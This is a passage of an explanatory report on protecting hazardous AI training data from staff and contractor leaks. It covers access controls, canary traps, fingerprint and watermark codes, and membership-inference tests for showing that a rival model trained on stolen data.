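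Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the company's commitments, which also cover Google DeepMind. Its "Security Level 2+" may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background and identity checks for people with sensitive access, and reviews of training data for signs of tampering. Google also judges that its existing background checks and access restrictions deal effectively with staff who might misuse a model's dangerous abilities, but this judgement does not cover data theft. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new level but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

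Both companies refer to the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a US research institute. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop. Google adopts the goals of these levels but not RAND's list of measures.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Where Google and Anthropic recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No recommendation |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Google, with added insider measures, for models that could greatly assist weapons development, cyberattacks or manipulation |
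| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Google, for models that substantially speed up AI progress |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Both, for models that can automate AI research; Anthropic also for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No recommendation |

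RAND first covers insider threats at level 3, so Google's Level 2+ adds some protection against them earlier. But RAND wrote the levels for model weights, and a company could protect its weights very well while still letting most of its staff open its rubrics.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, published guidance on securing AI data. *AI Data Security* advises organisations to classify their data, restrict access to it, encrypt it and delete it securely. It also advises giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. Applied to training, this would mean guarding a model as closely as the hazardous data used to train it.

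The agencies focus mostly on whether data is trustworthy, for example whether someone has poisoned it or a supplier has passed on bad material. They pay less attention to employees who copy good data. RAND's security levels cover theft, but of model weights rather than training data. A lab that wants to protect training data from its own staff therefore has to combine the agencies' guidance with RAND's levels.

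Outsiders have few ways to check whether companies keep their promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits with access to confidential information, covering a company's information security as well as its models. For now, the published commitments are better evidence of companies' intentions than of their practices.

### Controls for contractors

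Contractors are harder to control than staff, partly because there are so many of them. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic later concluded that many of these vendors could not have screened out even relatively unskilled people seeking chemical or biological weapons. If each person's yearly chance of misusing access, q, were 0.0005, a group this size would include about 25 misusers a year.

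In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. They did not take weights or reach customer data. Anthropic closed the route the same day, but it had been open for several weeks. A contractor's account should therefore have access only to what the current task requires, and the lab should test this limit.

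Splitting up the work gives each contractor less to steal. If 400 people share the 20,000 virus examples equally, each sees 50, or 0.25 per cent. The supplier can also hide the client's name. But every contractor needs the instructions, which may be worth more to a competitor than the examples.

Splitting up a task works badly when an expert has to see the whole rubric to do it. Suppose a single mistake about how a virus spreads affects three items in a 20-item rubric. An expert who sees the full rubric can decide to deduct points once, but three experts who each see one affected item will all deduct points, and the answer will lose too many. Whoever writes the rubric also has to weigh each item against the rest. Judging danger is just as hard to divide, because an answer can be dangerous as a whole even if each sentence is harmless.

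The lab can still divide the rubrics among experts, so that each expert sees only some of them, but sees those in full. It can also reserve the hazardous rubrics for a small group that it has vetted itself. However, few people have the right expertise, so the same experts may work on many batches and eventually see much of the collection.

Experts who need to see everything can work through a locked-down remote desktop. The contractor's own computer shows only the screen of a machine in the lab's data centre, where the files stay. The lab can turn off copying, printing and downloads, and it gets its own access log instead of depending on the supplier's. A remote desktop cannot stop someone from photographing the screen or remembering what was on it.

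The access log is useful only if the account holder is the person at the keyboard. People who work from home can share an account, or sell it to someone who would have failed the screening. The lab then doesn't know everyone who has seen the data. Suppliers can check a worker's face against an identity document at sign-up and again at random times, and tie each account to a physical security key. Repeated face checks are intrusive and will sometimes lock out honest workers, so they are best reserved for the most sensitive projects.

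Subcontracting can also leave the lab unaware of who has its data. A supplier that runs short of biologists may pass work to another firm, which may pass it on again. The lab's contract can require its written consent for every subcontractor and apply the same security rules to each of them. OpenAI has promised to directly approve everyone with access, and it could hardly do so unless its suppliers accepted a limit like this.

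Audit rights let the lab check whether a supplier is following the contract. For example, the lab can pick a document and ask for the names of everyone who opened it last month. A supplier that shares documents through public links, as Scale AI did, cannot provide these names. The lab can also compare active accounts with the people currently on the project.

Suppliers have good reason to resist audits, because they often work for competing labs and an auditor from one could see another's projects. An independent auditor would reduce this risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies show some of their most sensitive information only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors who see the data become insiders too, so their access should also expire when the audit ends.

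## How can a leaked copy be traced to the person who held it?

Some people need their own copy of sensitive training data, and access controls can't stop them from passing it on. Recipient fingerprints, the hidden marks that differ from copy to copy, can at least show whose copy leaked. Intelligence agencies have long used the same idea with documents. MI5, the British security service, called it a barium meal test, and a Tom Clancy novel of 1987 gave it the name "canary trap". (It has little to do with the canaries that test what a model has learned.)

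Suppose a memo has eight places where either of two wordings would do, such as "begin" or "start". Those choices give 2^8 = 256 different versions, enough to give each of 200 recipients a different one. Each choice is one bit, a 0 or a 1, and the eight bits together are the recipient's code. If a newspaper prints the whole memo, the code identifies one recipient's copy. If it quotes a passage with only four of the eight places, 12 or 13 recipients remain.

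After a series of leaks at Tesla in 2008, Elon Musk reportedly set a canary trap by sending each employee a slightly different version of an email. The company's general counsel then forwarded his own version, which employees could leak without being identified. A canary trap works only if recipients don't share their copies, or if the system marks each shared copy differently.

### Made-up names in a voter list

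A recent case in Canada shows this method working on a large dataset. Elections Alberta, which runs the province's elections, gives political parties copies of its list of about 2.9 million voters. Each copy has features that identify its recipient, according to Elections Alberta's *Alleged Inappropriate Distribution of List of Electors* (2026). In April 2026 a separatist group, the Centurion Project, had an online database that let anyone with the link look up voters' home addresses. The agency's lawyer told a court that every copy contains fake names. Investigators had found some of these names in the database and matched them to a copy that the Republican Party of Alberta received in 2025, Global News reported.

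A made-up name is strong evidence because nobody could have got it from another source. It can also appear in a partial leak. If a copy contains 20 made-up names and someone publishes a random tenth of the list, the chance that at least one of them appears is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Elections Alberta later checked petitions for the names planted in the party's copy, according to its *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026).

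The agency began looking into the leak on 27 April and had a court order against the group three days later. By then the addresses had been online for days, and the agency said that existing law did not allow it to stop a party from passing the list on. In September the province limited access by temporarily replacing the names and addresses in parties' copies with counts of voters, according to Farrell's *Alberta changes voter list rules, eyes new legislation after privacy breach* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Alberta proposes new restrictions, penalties for provincial voter list after leak* (2026) reports that a bill to restrict the list permanently followed in November.

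An AI company can plant made-up records in training data too, and decoy records can also raise an alarm when someone opens them. But a model learns from whatever is in its training data, so the made-up details have to be harmless, such as a fictional patient's name rather than an invented fact about a virus.

### How a secret key marks a dataset

Marking thousands of records by hand would take too long, so researchers used a secret key to choose where the marks go. Agrawal and Kiernan's *Watermarking Relational Databases* (2002) described how to mark a table by setting certain bits in some of its values. The key determined which bits to set and whether each became 0 or 1, so every copy had the same mark. The mark could identify the data's owner but not who had leaked the data. Li, Swarup and Jajodia's *Fingerprinting relational databases* (2005) extended the method to give each buyer's copy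 its own code.

Their scheme changes the least significant bits of numbers, where a small error does little harm. Text offers other choices, such as two phrases with the same meaning, two orders for the items in a list, or two harmless values. Take the 20,000 virus examples from the previous section, and suppose that 200 people each need a copy. The method, adapted to text, goes as follows:

1. The company combines the secret key with each recipient's serial number to compute that person's code, a string of 64 bits that looks random. It need not store the codes, since it can compute them again.
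2. For each example, it feeds the key and the example's ID into a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
3. The output decides whether the example gets a mark (say one in five does), where the mark goes, and which of the 64 bits it represents.
4. The output also decides which of the two wordings stands for 0 in this example. This varies from one example to the next and hides any pattern in the person's code.
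5. The company inserts the wording that matches the recipient's bit.

The generator might select a place in example 4,117 where either "for example" or "for instance" would fit, pair it with bit 3, and let "for instance" stand for 0. Everyone whose third bit is 0 then gets "for instance" there, and everyone else gets "for example".

To read a leaked copy, the company repeats these steps with the same key and doesn't need the original data. At each marked place, it counts the wording that appears as a vote for 0 or 1. About 4,000 examples have marks, so each of the 64 bits gets about 62 votes in a full copy. The majority determines each bit, so a few edits don't change the result. Someone with one copy and no key can't tell which of the many ordinary phrases are marks.

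Eight bits would be enough to tell the 200 people apart, but they leave no margin for error. An unmarked file also produces a string of bits when the company tries to read it, and this string may happen to be somebody's code. Li and colleagues show that the chance is at most the number of recipients divided by the number of possible codes:

8 bits: 200 ÷ 2^8 ≈ 78%

64 bits: 200 ÷ 2^64 ≈ 1 in 92 quadrillion

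The longer code also copes with partial leaks. The following estimates assume that nobody has altered the marks.

| Examples leaked | Marks among them | What the company can read |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | About 400 | All 64 bits, about nine times in ten |
| 200 | About 40 | About 30 bits |
| 20 | About 4 | About 4 bits |

Thirty bits are enough to identify the person whose copy leaked. Li and colleagues' basic version requires a complete code, but the company can compare whatever bits it has with the 200 codes it issued. The chance that an innocent person's code would match all 30 bits is about one in a billion. Four bits would leave about 13 possible people, and a single leaked example would reveal almost nothing about whose copy it came from.

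The leaked examples don't have to be a random selection for tracing to work. The key places marks without regard to content, so a spreadsheet of the 200 worst answers has about as many marks as any other 200 examples.

### When recipients compare copies

These codes work only against people who act alone. If two recipients compare their copies, every difference reveals a mark, and they can mix the two versions into a third whose code matches neither of theirs. With eight-bit codes, the third copy may well carry an innocent colleague's code, since most of the possible codes are assigned to someone.

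In the 1990s the cryptographers Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed codes to withstand collusion. They assumed that colluders can find a mark only where their copies differ, which they called the marking assumption. If all the colluders have the same bit in some position, the forged copy has it too, as Amiri explains in a thesis on fingerprinting. The colluders therefore unknowingly preserve the marks they share, and a long enough code will contain enough evidence to identify at least one of them.

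Boneh and Shaw's codes are very long. For 1,000 recipients and a 1% chance of error, Li and colleagues calculate a length of 51,695 bits against two colluders, 317,185 against three and 1,098,622 against four. The tracing procedure also outputs exactly one name for any file, even one with no marks. Li and colleagues fix this by adding a stretch of code that is the same in every copy. If that stretch doesn't match, the company accuses nobody. Colluders can't find it by comparing copies, because their copies don't differ there.

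Tardos's *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003) reduced the code length to roughly the square root of Boneh and Shaw's. His method assigns secret odds to each marked place. In one place, 95% of recipients might get the first wording and 5% the second, while another place might have a split of 40 to 60. A computer picks each recipient's wording at random using these odds. When a copy leaks, the company scores each recipient on how closely their copy matches it. In the version now commonly used, sharing a rare wording with the leaked copy raises the score a lot, sharing a common one raises it a little, and a mismatch lowers it. The company accuses only people whose score passes a threshold.

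If c is the number of colluders and ε is the chance of accusing a given innocent person, the code needs this many bits, with the logarithm rounded up:

100 × c² × ln(1/ε)

For three colluders and a one-in-a-million chance, ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, which rounds up to 14:

100 × 3² × 14 = 12,600 bits

Eight bits are enough to tell 200 recipients apart if each acts alone, but if they may collude, the code must be more than 1,500 times as long. With the longer code, the chance of accusing at least one innocent recipient is at most 1 in 5,000.

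Some papers, including *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011), give the formula with ln(n/ε) instead, where n is the number of recipients. The two versions are consistent because ε in these papers is the chance of accusing at least one innocent recipient. To keep that chance at one in a million for 200 recipients, the code needs 18,000 bits.

The code's length depends much more on the number of colluders than on the number of recipients. Planning for six colluders instead of three makes the code four times as long, while doubling the number of recipients adds at most 900 bits to the 18,000.

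Later work shortened the code. The 2011 paper reports a tighter analysis that replaced the 100 in the formula with 85. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, cut the code to about a fifth of its length, or about 2,500 bits in this example. Part of the saving comes from accepting a higher risk of missing the guilty, which a company may prefer to a higher risk of accusing the innocent. The rest depends on a statistical approximation. Nuida, Hagiwara and colleagues, in *Optimization of Memory Usage in Tardos's Fingerprinting Codes*, reduced the length to about 20.6% of Tardos's for large numbers of colluders.

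*Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) gives the constant as ½π², or about 4.9, for the usual scoring method and 2 for the best one. The 2011 paper gives the latter as 2 ln 2, about 1.4, but the two papers agree if the logarithm in the 2011 code-length formula is to base 2. These limits are for large groups of colluders, so a company planning for three colluders can't count on a code that short.

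Even the shorter codes need many marks. With one mark in each of the 20,000 examples, a 2,500-bit code gets eight votes per bit, but a 12,600-bit code gets fewer than two. The longer code would need five marks in every example to get eight. A one-page rubric with 20 items and two wordings for each can hold only 20 bits, which is enough to tell 200 people apart but not to withstand three of them comparing copies.

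A company also has to guess how many people might collude. In Li and colleagues' experiments with Boneh and Shaw's codes, tracing did not suddenly fail when more people colluded than the code allowed for. The experiments used synthetic numbers, with 100 trials for each setting.

Some newer schemes do not deal with collusion. *TableMark* (2026), which traces buyers of synthetic tables, leaves it to future work. It groups similar records and hides the code in the relative sizes of the groups, so the mark does not depend on any single record. This could suit synthetic training data, since a company that generates its own records can choose how many of each kind to make. TableMark outperformed earlier methods on tables based on four real datasets.

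### Do the marks survive editing?

A partial leak leaves the company with fewer votes, while editing makes some of the votes wrong. Suppose someone rewords the whole dataset, leaving 40% of the marked places unchanged and making the rest random. Half of the random ones will be right by chance, so 30% of the votes will be wrong. Under the model Li and colleagues use for random errors, the company would still recover a 64-bit code with 62 votes per bit perfectly more than nine times in ten. With only eight votes per bit, about a fifth of the bits in a 12,600-bit code would be wrong or tied.

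A code long enough to withstand collusion is less robust against editing, unless the data has room for many more marks. SBA Research (2020), an Austrian research centre, found a similar pattern when it tested fingerprints on tables. Schemes that put fewer marks in the data were generally easier to defeat, and the main remedy was to use a shorter code and more marks.

Heavy editing also reduces the differences between schemes. *TabularMark* (2024) compared three ways of watermarking a table of forest data. All three watermarks were generally easy to detect in unaltered data, and they performed about equally once an attacker had altered more than 30% of it. These watermarks identify the data's owner rather than the recipient of a copy, but recipient fingerprints also depend on enough of their small changes to the data surviving.

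Marks in tables are fairly hard to remove, because altering a column of measurements too much spoils it. With text, a language model can reword 20,000 answers and keep their meaning, and if no marked phrase survives, the company can't read the mark. Made-up facts last longer than marked phrases, because a faithful paraphrase keeps them.

Rewording also breaks the marking assumption, since it changes places where the colluders' copies agree. With Tardos's codes, this makes colluders harder to catch, but it does not make a false accusation more likely, because the computer drew the innocent people's codes at random and the forger has never seen them.

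Converting a spreadsheet to plain text keeps marks in the wording but may remove those in fonts and spacing, and routine cleaning can remove invisible characters. Sorting the records destroys any mark that depends on their order. Li and colleagues assume that record IDs survive or that the owner can restore them. In a dataset of questions and answers, the question could serve as the ID, provided it has no marks and nobody has changed it.

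Some marks are easy to spot even with only one copy. If a record gives a patient's age as nine and occupation as surgeon, somebody has probably changed one of the two. *The Curse of Correlations for Robust Fingerprinting of Relational Databases* (Ji, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2021) examines attacks that exploit relationships like the one between age and occupation. One defence is to make only changes that fit the rest of the record, as SBA Research's method for categorical data tries to do, but this leaves fewer places for marks.

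### Marking data inside an AI lab

Fingerprints suit data that a company sends to outsiders better than data that its own researchers share. A researcher reproducing a colleague's result has to confirm that they both used the same data, usually by comparing checksums, which are short strings computed from the whole file. Changing a single word changes the checksum, so each marked copy looks like a different dataset. Training on different copies may also produce slightly different models, so nobody can be sure whether a change in the results came from the experiment or the marks.

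Marks also interfere with deduplication. Labs remove repeated examples, partly because a model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated many times in its training data. If two people add their marked copies to a new collection, a search for exact duplicates will miss every pair that differs by a phrase. A search for near-duplicates will catch those pairs, but it may also lead to the deletion of examples that are similar for good reason.

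The marks' effect on training depends on what they change. Li and colleagues say that small errors in numerical tables barely change averages and do not affect tasks such as classification. Swapping one harmless phrase for another is probably just as safe. Changing a value in a grader is unsafe because the grader may then mark correct answers wrong.

Many researchers read the data from shared storage instead of receiving their own copy, so the lab has no separate file to mark for each person. It can instead keep one unmarked master for training jobs and add marks only when someone exports data or opens it on screen. Li and colleagues' scheme suits this because it handles each record independently, so the system can mark ten examples as a researcher opens them without preparing 200 versions of the whole dataset.

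The unmarked master needs the strictest protection, because a stolen copy of it cannot be traced to anyone. The secret key needs the same care, because anyone who has it can find the marks. Storage administrators should not have the key.

Showing each viewer a different wording on screen can confuse colleagues who are discussing the same example, and an expert who judges a dangerous answer has to see the exact text. A faint pattern across the screen works better in these cases. It may show up in a photograph, but it will not help if someone copies the text by hand. Print records can also help trace a leak, as they did when investigators identified Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency.

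### What a match proves

A match shows which copy a leaked file came from, and the company's records show which account received that copy, but neither shows who leaked it. In Alberta, the agency could name the party whose copy had leaked but did not know how someone else had obtained the list. The agency's lawyer said a party representative might have provided it, or somebody might have picked it up from a desk. The Centurion Project said a third party had supplied its data. On 7 May, a week after the court order, Alberta RCMP (2026), the federal police force in the province, confirmed that it was still investigating.

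Similarly, the holder of an account at an AI company may not be the person who leaked the file. Contractors sometimes share or sell their accounts. An intruder may have taken the file from the recipient's laptop, or a colleague may have used a computer that the recipient left unlocked. The recipient may also have given the file to a teammate who needed it for work. Google's door records wrongly showed Ding entering the building when a colleague scanned his badge.

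These possibilities usually matter more than errors in the code. Suppose the code has a one-in-a-million chance of pointing to the wrong copy, but in one leak out of 20, someone other than the account holder took the file. A company that always accuses the account holder will be wrong about 5% of the time, and a longer code won't lower that rate.

The accused person may also argue that the company tried many keys until one produced a match. Li and colleagues require long codes and long keys, which make a chance match very unlikely. The company can also deposit its key and marking procedure with an outside party before any leak. But a company that knows everyone's code could still fabricate evidence by marking a file itself. Cryptographers have designed a variant, asymmetric fingerprinting, in which only the recipient ever has the final marked copy.

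After a match, investigators still need to check who was using the account and what happened to the file. This is easier if each export, rather than each person, has its own code, because investigators can then see when the copy was made and which logs to search first.

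## How can it be shown that a model was trained on stolen data?

A company that suspects a rival of training on its stolen data usually has only the rival's model to examine. Its evidence is much stronger if it planted marks in the data before the leak, because it can then calculate how often its test would wrongly flag a model that never saw the data. Researchers disagree about whether an outsider can calculate this rate for unmarked data.

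### Canaries and the rank test

A canary is one made-up record that a company picks at random from many similar ones and plants in its dataset. A computer could generate 1,000 records from a harmless template, such as a fictional technician's name with a sample number, and pick one at random to plant among the 20,000 virus examples. The company keeps the other 999 secret.

To test a suspect model, the company runs all 1,000 records through it and calculates the loss for each. Loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token, and it is usually lower on text the model trained on. The company ranks the records from lowest loss to highest, and the p-value is the canary's rank divided by 1,000. If the canary ranks 30th, the p-value is 0.03, which is weak evidence that the model trained on it.

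Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, explain why this p-value is sound. A model that never saw the dataset may still assign much higher probability to some of the made-up names than to others. But the computer's pick did not depend on the model, so the canary is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. For any such model, however it was trained, the canary's chance of landing in the top k of N records is at most k/N.

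The calculation is valid only if the canary was picked at random, which rules out letting an employee choose a favourite name. The canary also must not reach the model by another route, such as a public web page that quotes it.

One canary from a list of 1,000 can't give a p-value below 0.001, but the company can get a lower one with a longer list or more canaries. For example, suppose it plants ten canaries, each from its own list of 1,000. If the model wasn't trained on the stolen data, three or more of them would land in the top 1% of their lists only about once in 9,000 tests.

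Filters can easily remove a canary made of random characters. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) uses plausible made-up facts instead. In its experiments, these facts survived filtering, and models memorised them from few insertions. The paper accepts that made-up facts could raise concerns about data quality, but argues that this matters only to people who took the data without permission. That argument fails for an AI lab, because the lab trains its own models on the same data. It would have to remove the canaries from its own copy or choose harmless facts.

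### Watermarks that shift word choice

A thief who takes only part of a dataset may miss the canary. A dataset watermark avoids this by spreading a faint pattern over all of the text. The idea comes from work on images. Sablayrolles and colleagues (2020) slightly altered the features that a model extracts from images, and could later detect the change in models trained on those images. They called such data radioactive (described in Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models*).

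In 2024 Sander and colleagues found the same effect in language models trained on text from a watermarked model. Their paper is a chapter of *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025). In a common version of such a watermark, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into a green list and a red list, and the model slightly favours green ones. A second model trained on this text picks up some of that preference. Sander's team detected it with a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

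A slight preference for green tokens is enough if there is plenty of text to test. If half the tokens are green, a model that never saw the data should produce about 5,000 green ones in 10,000, give or take 50. A suspect model that produces 5,250 gives a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. The same preference in only 400 tokens gives a p-value of about 0.16, which is very weak evidence. Both p-values assume that each token is an independent coin toss, which is not quite true of real text.

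*Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents **TRACE**, a method in which a language model rewrites every example. Each word is chosen by a small knockout tournament between candidates, and the results depend on the secret key. Averaged over all keys, each word is as likely to be chosen as it would be without the tournament, so the text reads naturally.

To test a suspect model, the company asks it questions from the dataset and collects about 100,000 tokens of answers. The company then uses another model to find the 40,000 tokens where the choice of word was most open, since a learned preference has the most effect there, and checks whether these tokens win more of their tournaments than they would by chance. The test needs only the model's answers, so it works on any model the company can query.

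Zhang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on four question-and-answer datasets. Ten of the 12 p-values were below 10^-8, and the highest was 0.05. Further training on 2.94 million unmarked examples raised one model's p-value from about 10^-94 to about 10^-36, which would still be overwhelming evidence.

The rewriting usually did little harm. Accuracy on maths problems fell by at most one percentage point, and for one model it rose by five. But another model gave clearly worse medical answers after training on the rewritten data. Their overlap with the reference answers fell from 0.30 to 0.17.

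The false positive rate is less certain. Tests on 12 combinations of clean models and datasets gave no p-value below 0.10, but 12 tests are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, a false positive rate as high as 22%. The p-values for clean models should also be spread evenly between 0 and 1, yet five of the 12 were 1.00 after rounding. This would practically never happen by chance, so the formula apparently does not describe clean models well. The error made false positives less likely in these tests, but it might make them more likely with another key, so a figure like 10^-94 can't be taken literally.

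**Word pairs.** Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, avoid this problem with a test that relies only on the random choice of the key. It works as follows:

1. The company lists a few hundred fairly common words from the dataset and draws 250 pairs of them at random. These pairs are the secret key.
2. A language model edits the examples so that the paired words appear together more often. If a question contains one word of a pair, the model adds the other or removes the first, provided the meaning stays the same. In one question it replaced "activity" with "action by people on the planet", which added the words "people" and "planet".
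3. The company asks the suspect model to write a question, 20,000 times over, and measures how often words appear together.
4. It compares the 250 secret pairs with all the other pairs that it could have drawn.

Suppose 10% of all possible pairs appear together unusually often in the model's questions. If the model never saw the data, about 25 of the 250 secret pairs should be among them. If 40 are, the p-value is about 1 in 500. As with a canary, this holds for any model, even if the tokens are not independent, because the company drew the pairs at random. Huang and colleagues also tried 1,000 random keys on two clean models, and the false positive rate generally stayed at or below the level they had set.

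They fine-tuned four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on three sets of 1,000 exam questions. The median p-value over five keys was below 0.01 for all 12 combinations of model and question set. At a cut-off of 0.05, the method detected the training in 58 of 60 runs. On the same questions, TRACE detected it in 36 of 60, so TRACE may be less reliable on small datasets than its original results suggest.

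Huang and colleagues then mixed one set of marked questions with increasing amounts of unmarked text. The table gives the median p-values.

| Marked share of fine-tuning tokens | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.00004 | 0.00000003 |
| 3.3% | 0.044 | 0.0005 | 0.009 | 0.0004 |
| 1.6% | 0.26 | 0.0009 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
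| 0.7% | 0.18 | 0.014 | 0.19 | 0.048 |

The larger models kept the signal better, which is encouraging because a rival's model would probably be much larger than any tested here. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the p-value stayed below 0.01 after random deletions or synonym swaps at rates of 20 to 30%. Huang and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and did not design the method to withstand someone deliberately rewriting the whole dataset.

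The edits are light, but they can change a question's correct answer. A language model acting as judge found that about 96% of the edited questions still had the same correct answer. At that rate, a dataset of 20,000 examples would have about 800 with a changed answer, so someone would have to check hazardous or expert material after marking it.

Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, tested how small a share of the training data can be watermarked and still leave a detectable trace. They had a model paraphrase 1,500 fictional documents with a green-list watermark and mixed these into the training data of a second model, which had 1.7 billion parameters. They then fed the watermarked documents to the trained model and checked, at each position, whether its top prediction for the next token was on the green list. This can detect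 weaker traces than examining the model's own answers. But it requires access to next-token predictions, which closed models such as Claude do not provide.

They calculated the p-value by scoring the model with a million random keys and checking where the real key ranked among them, rather than relying on a formula. This is the same rank test used with canaries, applied to keys.

In fine-tuning runs of 131 million tokens, the test perfectly separated models trained on marked data from clean ones when the marked share was 6.3%, the highest share tested, but did little better than chance at 0.05%, the lowest. In runs of about 10 billion tokens, one pass over the marked documents (0.005% of the total) left no detectable trace. Eight or 16 passes left a clear trace in models trained from scratch, but a much weaker one in a model that had already been through its main training.

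*Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2025) reports reliable detection when the marked text is less than 0.001% of the training data. Its method also needs token probabilities and uses paraphrases, chosen so that a scoring model assigns them about the same probability as the originals. The two teams used different marks and tests, so their results do not contradict each other, but a company should not assume that one pass over a small dataset will leave a detectable trace.

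Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found that some keys are "warm", meaning they score high even on models that never saw the marked data. One of the two keys in the large runs was warm. The p-values are correct on average over all keys, but a warm key gives false positives more often than the p-value implies. The company can reduce this problem by testing its keys on clean models first.

Paraphrasing a whole dataset also lowers its quality. When Huang and colleagues had a small model paraphrase exam questions with a weaker green-list watermark, the paraphrases preserved the right answer for only 82% of the questions in one set and about 91% in the other two.

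### Testing data that has no marks

Marks help only if they were in the data before the leak. For unmarked data, the simplest approach is membership inference, which Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They queried a model to try to determine whether a given record was in its training data. To do this, they trained a second model to recognise how the first model's predictions differ between records it was trained on and records it was not. The method could succeed against classification models trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

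Large language models are harder to test, partly because they often see each text only once in pretraining. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried LiRA, one of the strongest known tests. In LiRA, the tester trains many reference models, some with a given record and some without, and compares the suspect model's loss on that record with the losses in each group. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to 1 billion parameters.

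The measure of success was the AUC, the chance that a test scores a random training example above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. With ordinary training, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, depending on the size of the model, and larger models were not consistently easier to test. Using 256 reference models instead of 128 barely raised the AUC. The result for a single example is therefore weak evidence that a model was trained on it, even if the tester can train copies of the suspect model, which a rival could hardly do.

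The test works better when a model has trained on the same data more than once. When a small model trained twice on half as much data, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Stolen demonstrations may therefore leave a stronger trace than web text, because developers often train on a small fine-tuning dataset several times.

The base rate matters here too. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) tested LiRA on models trained with standard measures against overfitting, and assumed that only a small share of the tested records had been in the training data. Under these conditions, substantially fewer of LiRA's flags were correct, down from nearly all. Its scores were still useful for ranking records by how likely they were to have been in the training data.

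Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests also often flag records the model never trained on but that closely resemble a training example. They point out that an accused company could use this to discredit the evidence before a judge. Most of the virus questions could come from a textbook, so a rival could plausibly have similar ones of its own.

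**Dataset inference.** In 2024, Maini and colleagues proposed combining weak signals from many examples. Their method compares the model's scores on the disputed data with its scores on similar data that it is known not to have trained on. If training shifts the average score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the effect is far too small to notice in one example, but the p-value is about 0.01 with 1,000 examples in each set and about 3 in 10 million with 5,000. However, a difference in topic or style that shifts the scores by the same amount gives the same p-values.

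Dataset inference can easily produce a false positive. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, shuffled one blogger's posts, divided them at random into three groups and fine-tuned a model on one of them. They then used dataset inference to compare the other two groups, which the model had not seen. In all five versions of the experiment, the test wrongly concluded that the model had trained on one of these two groups, with p-values of 0.002 or less. The variety of topics across the posts was enough to mislead it.

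Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that every membership test on ordinary data has this problem, including tests that nobody has invented yet. The false positive rate is the chance that the same model, trained without the disputed data, would have scored as high. To measure it, someone would have to train the model again without that data. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact method, and could not afford the training anyway. Testers therefore compare the disputed data with other text that the model has not seen. Zhang, Das and colleagues find faults in each usual choice:

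- Text written after the model's developer stopped collecting data mentions newer events, so the model may find it less familiar for that reason alone.
- Text from just before and just after that date is more alike, but the developer may have collected that source months earlier. In that case the model has seen neither set.
- Unpublished drafts differ from the final version in quality. Publication also affects what other people write. A model that never trained on the Harry Potter books would still find Harry's name more familiar than one the author had considered and rejected, because reviews and fan sites are full of it.

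Publication is less of a concern for stolen internal data, because nobody has reviewed or quoted it in public. Differences between batches are still a problem, because a company's most similar unseen text is often a later batch that different people wrote under new instructions.

A company can largely avoid this by picking 2,000 of the 20,000 examples at random before anyone gets a copy, and locking them away from everyone, including its own researchers. A model that never saw the dataset should then perform about the same on the withheld examples as on the rest. The company should pick individual examples rather than whole batches. Zhao and colleagues also divided their posts at random, but they took several passages from each post, and passages from the same post resemble each other.

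Zhao and colleagues answer this objection by generating the comparison text. They cut the disputed text into snippets and train a model on some of them to complete a snippet from its opening words. The model then writes new endings for the other snippets. Paraphrases by GPT-4 did not work, because a small classifier could almost always tell them from the originals, partly by words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". The new endings still differ somewhat from the originals, so they train two classifiers to separate real from generated text. One is given only the text, and the other is also given the suspect model's scores. They count only the second classifier's advantage over the first as evidence of training. They report high detection rates and few false positives, although the correction is still an estimate.

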